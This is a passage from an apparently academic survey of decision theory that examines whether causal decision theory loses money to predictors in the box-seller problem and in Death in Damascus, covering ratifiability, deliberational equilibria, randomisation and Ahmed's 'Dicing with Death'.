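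In 1974, Aumann introduced a broader kind of equilibrium, in which players' acts can be correlated. For example, two drivers approaching a crossing can both follow a traffic light. Their acts are then closely correlated, but each does best to obey the light, given what she can infer from it about the other driver. In a correlated equilibrium, each player learns only her own part and has no reason to depart from it, given what it implies about the others. For the buyer, this means every act he might perform must be ratifiable.

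Skyrms applies his result about self-knowledge to such games. If it is common knowledge that every player will maximise expected utility and knows how she would break a tie, then each player is certain to choose a ratifiable act. If the players also started with the same credences, they are in a correlated equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium if they also already know what they will do.

Neither purchase is ratifiable, so the buyer and seller can't be in a correlated equilibrium if he might buy a box and she predicts with her usual accuracy. The seller still meets her part of the equilibrium condition, because emptying the box she predicts he will buy is her best reply to her information.

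A seller can't profit in any correlated equilibrium of this game, however well she predicts. In equilibrium, each act the buyer performs is at least as good as B1, given that he performs it. On average, he therefore does at least as well as he would by always taking B1 with her predictions unchanged, and the same is true of B2. Whatever mix of predictions she makes, always taking one of the two boxes would gain him at least 50 cents on average, so a buyer who loses money on average isn't in equilibrium with her.

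### A seller who follows a rule

The seller isn't really playing the game in the table, because she doesn't choose her column to maximise her profit. If she were free to fill the boxes for profit, she would never fill both for a buyer she expected to refuse. Filling them would make no difference to her if she were right, and if she were wrong, she would lose $2 instead of gaining $1. For similar reasons, she would do best to leave both boxes empty whatever she predicted. A buyer who expected that would decline, so neither of them would make any money.

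The buyer is interested only because the seller must follow a rule that always puts money in at least one box. The seller needn't even apply the rule herself. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and pass them to a seller who never looks inside. This further weakens the comparison with matching pennies. The usual reason to play even odds in matching pennies is to keep a clever opponent guessing, since she would exploit any other odds, but the buyer fails to keep the seller guessing.

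A closer model might be a Stackelberg game, in which the buyer moves first, as leader, and the seller, as follower, gets an imperfect look at his move before she fills the boxes. The leader ranks his acts by what he expects to get after the follower replies, and Skyrms credits Bernard Walliser with connecting this to ranking acts by their conditional payoffs. The buyer would therefore decline. A causal theorist would agree if the buyer really did move first, because his choice would then affect what went into the boxes.

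But the buyer doesn't move first, and the causal theorist will insist that this matters. The simultaneous game gets the causal order right but leaves out the correlation between the buyer's choice and the seller's prediction, while the leader-and-follower game includes the correlation but gets the causal order wrong. Choosing between them raises the original dispute between CDT and EDT, so game theory can't settle it. The buyer is playing well only in a different game, where his opponent's choice is independent of his own. A causal theorist can still defend the purchase by appealing to the buyer's credences about what is in the boxes, but the comparison with matching pennies doesn't strengthen that defence.

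### Death and Average Death

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, finds the same gap in Joyce's theory using Death in Damascus. Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If the traveller flees with probability x and Death goes to Aleppo with probability y, and the two are independent, the traveller's expected utility is

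1000 × [x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y] − x.

The deliberator treats y as fixed when he asks whether to raise or lower x. Raising x helps if 999 − 2000y is positive and hurts if it is negative, so he is indifferent when y is 999/2000. Since Death predicts perfectly, x must equal y. He then values his prospects at $499.50, even though he is certain to die and, on average, also wastes about 50 cents on the journey.

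Armstrong compares Death with Average Death, who knows the odds that the traveller will flee but not what he will do, and who chooses a city independently at the same odds. The correct value against Average Death is $499.50, but the deliberator arrives at the same odds and value against Death. Similarly, suppose one seller predicts each box at the buyer's own even odds, independently of his choice, while another is right three times in four and always names the other box when she is wrong. The buyer values each box at 50 cents in both cases, although on average he would gain 50 cents from the first seller and lose 25 cents to the second.

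Armstrong had withdrawn an earlier analysis, *Statistical Death in Damascus*, because it mistakenly set x equal to y before looking for the best x, which gives 1999/4000 instead of 999/2000. The two answers differ in value by only about an eightieth of a cent. Odds of 1999/4000 are the best to adopt against Average Death, who will match whatever the traveller adopts. But deliberation doesn't end there, because the deliberator looks only for the best reply to Death's present odds.

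Armstrong argues that Joyce's theory is an incomplete version of functional decision theory. In that theory, which comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. To show the connection, Armstrong adds a step that should make no causal difference. The traveller chooses a number X between 0 and 1, and he flees if a random number Z is smaller than X. Death foresees both numbers. Whatever X the traveller chooses, Death will be waiting for him, so choosing x is worth −x and he should choose 0, which means staying in Damascus. Armstrong thinks Joyce's Full Information principle requires the traveller to take this into account.

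A causal theorist can reject that last step. Death has already gone to one of the cities when the traveller chooses X, but −x is a conditional payoff, so using it to evaluate X treats the choice as if it moved Death. Armstrong expects this complaint and replies that the equilibrium approach has already given up strictly causal reasoning. That seems wrong about Joyce, whose agent uses his leanings only as evidence of where Death is, then compares the two cities without changing that belief. Armstrong is right that the deliberator assigns the same value to facing two very different opponents, but that doesn't commit Joyce to functional decision theory.

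### What happens if the agent learns from experience?

A deliberator reaches equilibrium by thinking about a single choice, but players who meet repeatedly can also reach one by learning. A well-known result is that players who act optimally on their beliefs will converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each initially gave some probability to the strategies the others actually use. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of strategies large enough to make this condition realistic, including every strategy a computer could follow. It then proves convergence for players who use a learning method called Thompson sampling. However, players in an ordinary repeated game respond to one another's past moves, while the seller responds to a prediction of the agent's current move.

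*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies artificial agents in environments that can respond to an agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. The agents are value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and favour the acts with the highest estimates. The paper proves that if such an agent converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning it chooses only acts that are optimal given the policy itself. A ratifiable policy always exists in this setting, but in some cases the agent normally can't converge to one and so never settles on any policy.

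Suppose the seller knows the learner's policy and, like Average Death, draws her prediction with the same probabilities. A learner that declines 98% of the time and tries each box 1% of the time will nearly always find the boxes full. Its trial purchases bring an average profit of $1.97, so it starts buying regularly. Once it takes B1 98% of the time, B1 brings an average loss of 94 cents, while an occasional trial of B2 still brings a profit of $1.97. The only ratifiable policy is to take each box half the time, and a learner that nearly always chooses the act with the best record can't stay at those odds.

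The learner has one advantage over the deliberator because it records what its purchases brought, so a run of empty boxes can push it back towards declining. Further deliberation never has this effect on the buyer.

This example depends on a seller who predicts only the learner's odds. If she instead predicts each choice with 75% accuracy, including the trial purchases, the learner will record an average loss of 25 cents for each box it buys and no gain or loss for declining. It will learn to decline, because those records estimate conditional payoffs. The theorem therefore gives a ratificationist little support. It describes what happens to a certain kind of learner when the environment responds to its policy, and the same learner would learn to choose as EDT recommends if it faced a different kind of predictor.

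*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of only learning a value for each act. It implements agents for simple choice problems, some of them like Newcomb's. These agents consider a range of possible probabilities and choose the policy whose lowest expected reward across that range is highest. This resembles the cautious rule that lets the buyer decline, except that the agent applies it to policies. An agent who compared policies in the seller's original offer would prefer always declining to always taking B1, but a causal theorist accepts that comparison only if the agent chooses a policy before the seller makes her prediction.

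## Does randomising defeat the predictor?

If the buyer picks his box by flipping a free, fair coin, and the seller can't foresee how it will land, his average loss of $0.25 becomes an average gain of at least $0.50. The coin helps him only by lowering her accuracy from three in four to one in two, and gives him no information about the boxes.

### Who has to toss the coin?

Plain CDT never requires the buyer to toss his coin, because tossing it is among his best acts only when the boxes tie, and then CDT also allows him to take either box outright. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer who breaks ties alphabetically can therefore obey CDT without ever using his coin. A seller who knows his habit leaves B1 empty and keeps the buyer's dollar every time. Zollman imagines an agent with a drawer of coins of different biases. When two acts tie, tossing any of the coins ties with them, so the coins give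 her more options but no reason to choose one option over another.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) allows an agent at equilibrium to perform any act that still has positive credence, or any mixture of such acts. The buyer may therefore choose a box with a fair coin or a biased one, and at equilibrium values all these coins equally, even though some lose money. Suppose a coin selects B1 nine times in ten, and the seller knows its bias but can't foresee how it will land. She predicts B1 every time, so the buyer finds the full box one time in ten and loses 70 cents on average. Any coin that favours one box by more than two to one loses money against her.

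A ratificationist who counts mixed acts among the buyer's options has to choose the fair coin. If the buyer supposes he has chosen the nine-to-one coin, he expects B1 to be empty, and taking B2 outright looks better than tossing the coin. Harper assumes that a predictor can foresee which mixture an agent chooses but not the outcome of the randomising device. He also thinks an agent may not need a device, because someone who is evenly divided and then chooses on a whim has become a chance device himself. This doesn't help a buyer if the seller has studied his whims and can predict them.

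The coin also changes what the cautious rule recommends. Under that rule, the buyer judges each act by the least favourable of several credence functions, and without a coin he declined. If the seller's errors are evenly split and tossing gives no evidence of her prediction, the toss is worth at least 69 cents under every function in his set, so he should toss. But Zollman describes a problem with preferring a mixed act in this way. Once the coin has landed on B1, the lowest value of B1 is −$0.25 again, and the buyer would rather decline. He would do better to have a friend toss the coin and buy the box without telling him which one.

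### An extra cent in one box

The coin is harder to justify in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the offer where B1 always holds an extra cent. If a buyer is sure that the seller predicted a purchase, and thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box, he values B1 at 51 cents, B2 at 50 cents and the fair coin at 50.5 cents. Plain CDT therefore rules out the coin, although flipping it would gain him 50.5 cents on average. He takes B1 instead, and loses 99 cents if the seller foresaw that choice.

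As before, deliberation restores the tie when his credence that he will take B1 is about 50.3%. Suppose that whenever the seller is wrong about a purchase, she has predicted the other box. At that credence, each box is then worth 50.5 cents to him, and so is using any coin to choose between them. He may toss again, but he may also still take B1 every time.

Harper makes a similar change to Death in Damascus. He assigns −100 to dying and 0 to a reprieve, then adds 5 for staying in Damascus, where the man could visit his mother. A fair coin still gives the man his best guarantee, an average of −47.5 wherever Death looks for him. Similarly, a fair coin guarantees the buyer an average of 50.5 cents whichever box the seller has emptied.

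Harper adds that the man's deliberation would still end at one half, but the payoffs Harper uses imply otherwise. The man values the cities equally only when he is 52.5% confident that Death will look in Damascus. Since Death is a nearly perfect predictor, the man must then be about 52.5% confident that he will stay there. The odds that give an agent the best guarantee can therefore differ slightly from the credences at which deliberation stops.

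### How unpredictable does the buyer have to be?

At the $3 prize, the seller has to be right more than two thirds of the time to make money, so the buyer can profit without following the coin every time. After the toss he still values the boxes equally, so CDT gives him no reason to override the result but doesn't require him to follow it. Suppose he follows the coin in a fraction f of his purchases and otherwise picks by habit, with the seller still right three times in four about his habitual picks. Her overall accuracy is

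f/2 + 3(1 − f)/4.

This falls to two thirds when f is one third, so with the $3 prize he makes money if he follows the coin more than a third of the time.

But the seller can change the prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that if her accuracy is above one half, she can profit from a range of prizes. The prize has to exceed $2, so that a causal buyer always wants one of the boxes, and it has to be small enough that the prizes she loses through wrong predictions total less than buyers pay her. She earns most with a prize just above $2. The table assumes that she fills one box for every buyer.

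| How often she predicts the right box | Prizes that make her a profit | Most she can earn per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | 10 cents |
| 67% | $2.00 to $3.00 | 33 cents |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | 50 cents |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | 80 cents |

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causal buyer has to be completely unpredictable to be safe. They are right that he loses if he is at all predictable, but his loss shrinks as the seller's predictive advantage shrinks. A buyer who follows the coin nearly every time would lose very little.

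People seem to find it hard to randomise without a device. One sign is the online program that beats its human opponents at rock-paper-scissors. Another, which Halpern (2018) mentions in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, is that the game has tournaments, a world championship and books on strategy. He infers that the champions don't choose evenly at random, since a player who did so couldn't expect to do better than an opponent.

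A causal theorist might still reply that a predictable person isn't really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer think their counterexample involving a deterministic program extends beyond software, because someone could in principle emulate an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically and so predict its choice. Giving the program an ordinary random-number routine wouldn't help either, because such routines calculate their output from a starting value that the seller might also know.

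The reply also implies that whether an agent follows CDT depends on the predictor's accuracy. Two buyers could have the same credences and reach the same choice by the same reasoning, yet only the one facing a poor predictor would count as following the theory. CDT normally judges a choice by the agent's beliefs and desires, and by that standard both buyers choose correctly.

### What if the seller punishes randomising?

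So far the seller has responded to the coin only by lowering the prize. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, warns that someone could penalise an agent for randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how the seller might do this.

The seller may well foresee that the buyer will toss a coin, even if she can't foresee how it will land. She could then leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. If she does, no act is ratifiable, including any mixed act. If he supposes that he will toss the coin, he expects both boxes to be empty and would rather decline. Declining and taking a box outright are unratifiable for the same reasons as before.

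But this penalty doesn't guarantee that a causal buyer will pay. If he thinks she probably expected him to toss, he also thinks both boxes are probably empty. Suppose she predicts perfectly which of his four acts he will choose, though not how the coin will land. Let m be his credence that he will toss it. If he gives declining no credence and divides the rest equally between the boxes, each box holds money with credence (1 − m)/2. Each is therefore worth

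3(1 − m)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − 1.5m dollars,

and so is tossing the coin. With m at 0.5, every purchase is worth −$0.25, and plain CDT has him decline. The seller foresaw this and filled both boxes. He keeps his dollar only because he was wrong about what he would do.

For a buyer who deliberates, every value of m up to 1/3 gives an equilibrium in which the three ways of buying are worth the same, and at least as much as declining. In other equilibria, he gives declining some credence d of up to 1/3, m is 1/3 + d, and every act is worth $0. Under Joyce's rule, the outcome depends on his starting credences. If he starts with equal credence in the two boxes, the three ways of buying are always worth the same, so his credences in them stay in the same proportions.

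| Chance he would toss, if he bought (at the start) | Final credence in tossing | Final credence in declining | Final value of each way of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | $0.20 |
| 33% | 33% | 0% | $0.00 |
| 50% | 44% | 11% | $0.00 |
| 80% | 59% | 26% | $0.00 |

In the first row he must buy. In the others he may buy or decline, but he always thinks he is more likely to buy. He loses the full dollar on every purchase, because the seller has left nothing in the box he gets, whether he takes it outright or tosses the coin. So the penalty sometimes lets him keep his money, but it makes buying more expensive.

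The seller does better if she can watch the buyer choose. She fills the boxes according to her prediction of which box, if any, he will end up with, and removes the money if she sees him randomise. If she always notices, tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty and loses him $1, so a causal buyer never tosses it. He then faces the original offer, where he buys a box outright and loses money on average.

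The predictor doesn't have to notice every coin toss. Suppose the buyer thinks each box is equally likely to be the full one, and the predictor catches a toss with probability c. The toss is then worth 0.5 − 1.5c dollars, while choosing a box outright is still worth 50 cents. Even a 1% chance of being caught makes the toss 1.5 cents worse, so CDT forbids it. Yet someone who buys by coin toss does better on average than someone who buys by habit if c is below one half, and makes a profit if c is below one third.

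The formula 0.5 − 1.5m has the same form, but m affects the decision differently. When the seller punishes a predicted toss, the buyer's credence that he will toss is evidence that both boxes are empty, so it lowers the value of buying a box, whether he tosses or chooses one outright. When she punishes an observed toss, the punishment lowers only the value of tossing. Choosing a box outright avoids it, so doing that looks like a bargain again.

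He could try tossing the coin at home, before she can see him. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another scheme that doesn't rely on watching him. The seller empties the boxes if she predicts that he will randomise, but she raises the prize to make up for his suspicion that they are empty. Suppose he is 50% confident that neither box holds money. He must then think that at least one of the boxes has a 25% or higher chance of holding money, so a prize above $4 is enough to tempt him. If she is right 90% of the time and uses $5, she pays out at most 50 cents on an average sale and keeps at least 50 cents. She has to know his credences in advance, and she has to be more accurate if he is more suspicious. If he is 90% confident that both boxes are empty, the prize has to exceed $20, and she can be sure of a profit only if she is wrong less than one time in twenty.

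### Is it fair to punish a coin toss?

Defenders of mixed acts can object that these penalties are arbitrary. Armendt discusses a case of Paul Weirich's in which Death knows when the man is using a mixed strategy and interrupts his appointments to find him wherever he is. Armendt says problems like this restrict the agent's options from outside. But he also warns against adding options to a decision problem and then presenting a solution to the revised problem as a solution to the original. That warning applies to giving the buyer a coin, since Oesterheld and Conitzer's original offer excluded one.

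It would be harder to claim that the penalties are impossible. The buyer can't foresee how the coin will land, but he may decide to toss it for ordinary reasons, and Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason for that decision to be less predictable than any other. Harper can't easily disagree, because he already assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the man chooses. A ratificationist could suppose instead that the buyer can hide whether he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the ratificationist might as well say that cases like Newcomb's problem are impossible or irrelevant.

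Halpern proves that some act, possibly a mixed one, is ratifiable if two conditions hold. First, performing a mixture must yield just the corresponding mixture of outcomes. Second, randomising must provide no evidence of its own, which means that the agent's beliefs on supposing that she randomises are the weighted average of her beliefs on supposing that she performs each act. A penalty for an observed toss violates the first condition, and a penalty for a predicted toss violates the second. Harper would call the resulting problems pathological. Halpern disagrees about violations of the first condition, since people find randomising mentally demanding.

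Halpern also gives an example in which nobody punishes randomising but no act is ratifiable. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he predicts the agent won't choose. If he predicts that she will randomise, he puts the money in the red box. If she supposes that she will take either box outright, the other looks better, and if she supposes that she will randomise, taking red outright looks better. Yet if the predictor is right, an agent who tosses a fair coin gets an average of $500, and one who randomises with a 99% chance of red gets an average of $990. If she chooses red for certain, she gets nothing. Perhaps this sudden drop is a better reason than hostility for finding such predictors strange.

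No such drop would occur if the seller could learn about the buyer's odds only from samples. Suppose she runs a copy of him twice, and the copy uses its own random device. If the two runs differ, she concludes that he randomises, and she leaves both boxes empty. If both runs take the same box, she fills the other one, and if neither run takes a box, she fills both.

If the buyer flips a fair coin to choose a box, he still loses 25 cents on average, because the copy takes the same box twice only half the time, and he then finds the full one only half the time. But he could use a device that declines about 53% of the time and otherwise takes either box with equal chance. Each box is then full one third of the time, so its expected value equals its price. All his acts have the same expected value, and using the device is ratifiable. Halpern's proof method applies to any seller of this kind,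 since a small change in the buyer's odds changes the boxes' average contents only slightly. The buyer breaks even on average with this device. He would also break even by declining outright, but that is still not ratifiable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't expect a good decision theory to earn the most in every problem, because for any theory someone could invent an unfair problem that pays people simply for following a different one. They object to CDT because the buyer loses money he could have kept by walking away. He can still walk away for free when the seller punishes coin tosses, so the penalty may unfairly deny him a profit, but it doesn't force him to buy.

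## Will the deliberator pay for a randomising device?

A buyer who has deliberated to equilibrium may toss a free coin, because tossing it has the same expected utility as taking either box. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed considers a case in which the coin costs money. He presents it as a counterexample to CDT, because an agent who follows CDT won't pay even a small fee for a good chance of staying alive.

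### A coin for sale in Damascus

Ahmed adds a third option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the traveller can toss a fair coin, going to Aleppo on heads and staying in Damascus on tails. If she chooses a city herself, Death is almost certain to be there. He may also have foreseen whether she would pay for the toss, but he can't foresee how the coin will land.

Let survival be worth 100, death 0 and the fee 1, and let q be her credence that Death is in Damascus. Then

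U(Aleppo) = 100q,

U(Damascus) = 100(1 − q),

U(coin) = 50 − 1 = 49.

The coin is worth 49 whatever q is, because it sends her away from Death half the time wherever he is. The values of the two cities sum to 100, so at least one city is always worth 50 or more. No credences can therefore make the coin her best act, just as none could make it best for the buyer to decline. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT against Ahmed's case, accepting this proof but denying that the traveller ought to pay.

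Deliberation does not lead her to pay. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that she will pay and divides the rest equally between the cities. Assume also that if Death predicted that she would pay, he is equally likely to have gone to either city. Each city is then worth 50 and the coin 49, so she becomes less confident that she will pay. Because the acts differ in value only by the fee, she needs 69 rounds under Joyce's rule to become more likely to refuse than to pay. But her credence that she will pay can settle only at zero, because the coin is never among her best acts. She ends up evenly divided between the cities, each worth 50.

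Of 1,000 travellers who pay for the coin, about 500 survive. If Death is right 99 times in 100 about people who choose for themselves, about 10 of 1,000 who refuse survive. The conditional payoff is 49 for the coin and 1 for either city, so a traveller who followed EDT would pay any fee below 49 for the coin.

If the merchant instead paid the deliberator 1 to toss the coin, tossing it would be worth 51, and in the only equilibrium she would be certain that she will toss it. A difference of 2 in the price would therefore raise her chance of living from almost none to even.

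### Why the coin looks worthless

At equilibrium, the traveller thinks she would have an even chance of surviving whether she went to Aleppo or stayed in Damascus. Yet her credence that she will survive is only 1%, because Death is probably in whichever city she chooses. These beliefs are consistent. CDT uses her beliefs about each city and ignores her belief about "whichever city I choose", since that isn't one of her acts. In effect, she values choosing for herself as if her choice were as unpredictable as the coin, so she sees no reason to pay for the coin.

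Death's accuracy therefore doesn't affect how much she will pay for a coin. Both cities are worth 50 at equilibrium whether he is right 51% of the time or always. But measured by conditional payoff, a free coin is worth 100(a − ½) more than choosing a city, where a is the probability that he is right. The difference is 1 if he is right 51% of the time and 50 if he is always right.

*Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, describes a bet that exploits the same gap. When the traveller chooses a city, she can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if she survives. At equilibrium, she thinks going to Aleppo with a ticket is worth $4.50 more than going without one. She therefore buys a ticket, and if Death is never wrong, she always loses her dollar.

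Her refusal also depends on when the merchant arrives. Suppose he comes a day early and she must decide now whether to pay. If she refuses, she will choose a city tomorrow, and she knows Death can predict that choice. Assume that Death is never wrong about travellers who refuse, and that he picks a city at random for those he expects to pay. If b is her credence that she will pay, refusing is worth 50b and paying is worth 49. These are equal when b is 0.98, so deliberation ends with her almost certain that she will pay. Death and the coin are the same as before, but she now compares the coin with leaving the choice to herself, rather than with each city separately.

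### Can Death foresee how she will break the tie?

Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, points out that Ahmed assumes Death can foresee how an undecided traveller will end up choosing, but not how the coin will land. Schwarz also considers the other possibilities. With the payoffs used above and a Death who makes no mistakes about what he can foresee, the average results are:

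| What Death can foresee | Traveller who follows CDT | Traveller who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks a tie | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only how she breaks a tie | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does worse than CDT in two of the four cases. When Death can foresee neither the coin nor how she breaks ties, the follower of EDT pays for protection she already has. When he can foresee only the coin, EDT lets her choose a city outright, and he is there. But the follower of CDT does well in these cases only because Death happens not to know how she breaks ties. She doesn't stay undecided in order to be unpredictable, and she would stay undecided even if he knew. The seller of boxes is like Death in Ahmed's case, since she has studied buyers' habits but can't predict a fair coin.

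Lu doubts that such a predictor makes sense, because it is unclear how Death could know how the traveller's deliberation will end if she can't know this herself. Her past behaviour may be a poor guide, since she has never been in this situation before. Lu thinks that simulating her reasoning would only show Death that she reaches an equilibrium, where she favours neither city.

The argument about simulation leaves out whatever breaks the tie. If she always takes the first option alphabetically without noticing it, a simulation that includes this habit will predict her choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls such a mental coin pseudo-random: the agent sees no pattern in the results except their frequencies, but Death can predict them. A seller who has dealt with many buyers can also extrapolate more easily than Death, who meets each traveller once. Ahmed's argument doesn't need a near-perfect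 predictor. With a fee of 1, payers do better on average than refusers if Death is right more than 51% of the time.

Lu adds that if the traveller can turn herself into a chance device, as Harper suggested, she has no reason to pay for one. She could even toss the penny she would have given the merchant. But Ahmed's traveller has no free way to be unpredictable. Lu's advice would be good if she had one, but it adds an option to the problem, which Armendt warned against.

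Schwarz has a better reply, which denies that CDT recommends indecision when Death can foresee how the indecision will end. In Skyrms's model, the value of the status quo is normally the average of the acts' values, which is 50 for a traveller evenly divided between the cities. But if Death never errs, a traveller in that state is certain to die, so Schwarz argues that the status quo is worth 0. Plommer objected to the same kind of averaging in Arntzenius's theory. On Schwarz's valuation, all three acts are worth more than the status quo. She can't become more confident of all three, because her credences already sum to 1, so she isn't in equilibrium. Nor is she in equilibrium if she is certain that she will pay, because going straight to a city would then save the fee.

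On this view CDT doesn't tell her to refuse the coin, because it doesn't permit any choice. Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it has some appeal, which he illustrates with a case where the traveller loses her arms if she uses the coin. If she is confident that she will use it, she is also confident that Death didn't choose his city by predicting hers. Going straight to Aleppo would then give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because choosing a city is clearly wrong and they assume that one of the options must be rational.

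The example shows that someone who pays for the coin may have reason to regret it, but with Ahmed's small fee she has very little to regret. If she supposes that she pays, going straight to a city would be worth only 1 more than paying. If she supposes that she goes to Aleppo, and Death is right 99% of the time, going to Damascus would be worth 98 more. None of her options is ratifiable, but paying for the coin comes much closer than going straight to a city.

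Schwarz also suggests that a further rule could choose among states that aren't equilibria by comparing what each is worth once we take the prediction into account. Deciding to toss the coin then has the highest value, 49. This is the answer most people want, but the rule amounts to ranking states of mind by their conditional payoffs. A causal theorist who adopts it has to explain why conditional payoffs matter when there is no equilibrium but not in Newcomb's problem, which has one.

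### Is the payers' record a reason to pay?

Solomon held that causal theorists can't appeal to average results in the Frustrater, because they reject such appeals in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist could likewise reject an appeal to the average results of travellers who pay for the coin. Lu takes a similar position, conceding that followers of CDT will do badly if the case is genuine and they have no other way to randomise.

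Lu supports the refusal with two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper predicts her shot by watching her face and muscles, so she should use the gadget. CDT recommends this too, because the gadget makes the information he relies on useless. In the second, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar her hand without helping her score. Lu also thinks people want Ahmed's coin because they imagine that Death is still watching.

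But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed, 1,000 kickers would score about 10 goals without the randomising device and 500 with it. A kicker can want to use it without believing that it affects the goalkeeper, because he has already chosen a side and, without the device, she will almost certainly shoot to that side.

The argument also works in causal terms. Suppose a traveller refused the coin and is about to die. With Death's location held fixed, she would have had an even chance of living if she had tossed it. Paying would therefore have given 99 in 100 refusers a better prospect than the city they chose. The same is not true of anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box would always have brought her $1,000 less.

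In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can also say that people who take one box do better because they had better options. They can't say this in Damascus, where payers and refusers can all choose a safe city, a fatal city or a coin worth 49. The refusers do worse because they nearly always choose the fatal city.

A causal theorist can reply that tossing the coin was never the best option. Wherever Death is, going to the other city would save the traveller for certain. She cannot know which city that is before she chooses, but by her present credences at least one city always has a higher expected value than the coin. This reply is consistent with CDT, but it relies on those credences, and nearly all travellers who refuse the coin on the basis of such credences die.

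Solomon defends indifference to the coin when it is free. The objective chance that the traveller will die if she goes to Aleppo is either 1 or 0, depending on where Death is, and at equilibrium she thinks these are equally likely. Tossing the coin makes her chance of dying one half wherever Death is, so it is as likely to increase her risk as to reduce it. Risk aversion doesn't favour the coin either. With the risk function Solomon uses, r(p) = p², each city is worth 25 at equilibrium, and the coin is worth 24 after the fee of 1.

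However, Solomon describes one half as the traveller's credence that she will die conditional on choosing Aleppo. Conditional on that choice, she should be almost certain that she will die. One half is only her unconditional credence that Death is in Aleppo, and Ahmed objects to her relying on it.

Lu finally compares the case to a demon who punishes people for deliberating as CDT requires, and says that no theory can be blamed for the bad circumstances its followers face. But Death doesn't punish travellers for how they reason. A follower of EDT who went to Aleppo outright would be just as likely to die, and the merchant will sell his coin to anyone.

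### Levinstein and Soares's cases

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's case, under the name Random Coin, to argue for functional decision theory. Life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so under CDT the coin has an expected value of $499 and at least one city has an expected value of $500 or more. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin, but Lu thinks they should refuse it.

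When no coin is for sale and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, deliberation leaves the traveller 49.95% confident that she will flee, as in Armstrong's example. An earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that her actions should match these credences in the long run, since otherwise the credences would be poorly calibrated. If they do match, she pays for the journey almost half the time. She may therefore pay $1 for a journey that can't save her, even though she won't pay the same amount for a coin that might.

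Levinstein and Soares accept that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they add Death on Olympus, which they consider a problem for every standard version. The traveller can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Death predicts perfectly and will be wherever she goes, so climbing leaves her $500 better off and choosing either city leaves her with nothing. But wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT forbids the climb.

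This case applies to more theories than Random Coin does, but a causal theorist can dismiss it more easily. She already rejects taking one box in Newcomb's problem because taking both is better in every state, and she can reject the climb for the same reason. She can't reject the coin this way, because neither city is better than the coin in every state. If Death is in Damascus, the coin is better than staying there, and if he is in Aleppo, the coin is better than going there.

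Levinstein and Soares blame CDT for ignoring a link between the traveller's choice and Death's. They think that if she had refused the coin and gone to Aleppo, Death would have been in Aleppo. Functional decision theory takes such links into account, so it recommends the coin. But one can favour the coin without accepting their claim about Death, because most travellers who refuse the coin would have had a better chance of surviving with it even if Death's location had stayed the same.

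### What is a coin worth to the buyer?

Suppose the buyer can pay for a coin whose tosses the seller can't predict. The price and the prize are as before, and the seller fills only one box for anyone she expects to buy. If she expects a coin toss, she chooses which box to fill at random. The table shows what a free coin would be worth to someone who is certain to buy a box.

| How often the seller is right about an outright purchase | Average result of buying outright | Average result with a free coin | Value of the coin by conditional payoff |
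|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.35 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| 75% | −$0.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 90% | −$0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| 100% | −$1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The deliberator won't pay anything for the coin in any of these cases. At equilibrium he values each box at 50 cents, and buying a box chosen by coin toss is worth 50 cents minus the fee. The same is true at other credences, because one of the boxes is always worth at least as much as the average of the two.

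Measured by conditional payoff, the coin is worth up to 75 cents against the original seller, but only to someone who would otherwise buy a box outright. A follower of EDT would otherwise decline to buy a box and keep his dollar, so he would pay at most 50 cents for the coin, as would a causal theorist who adopted Schwarz's further rule.

If the coin costs one cent, 1,000 buyers who pay for it gain about $490 in total after $10 in fees, while 1,000 who refuse it lose about $250.

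Any fee or inconvenience, however small, breaks the tie that permits a buyer to toss a free coin. A buyer who even slightly dislikes the mental effort of randomising, which Halpern mentioned, has a reason to pick a box by habit, so the seller doesn't have to punish him for tossing a coin.

Deliberation therefore saves the buyer the cent he would have spent on the coin, but it exposes him to the seller's full advantage from predicting him, which is 75 cents per box.

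## Do graded, benchmark and tournament theories avoid the loss?

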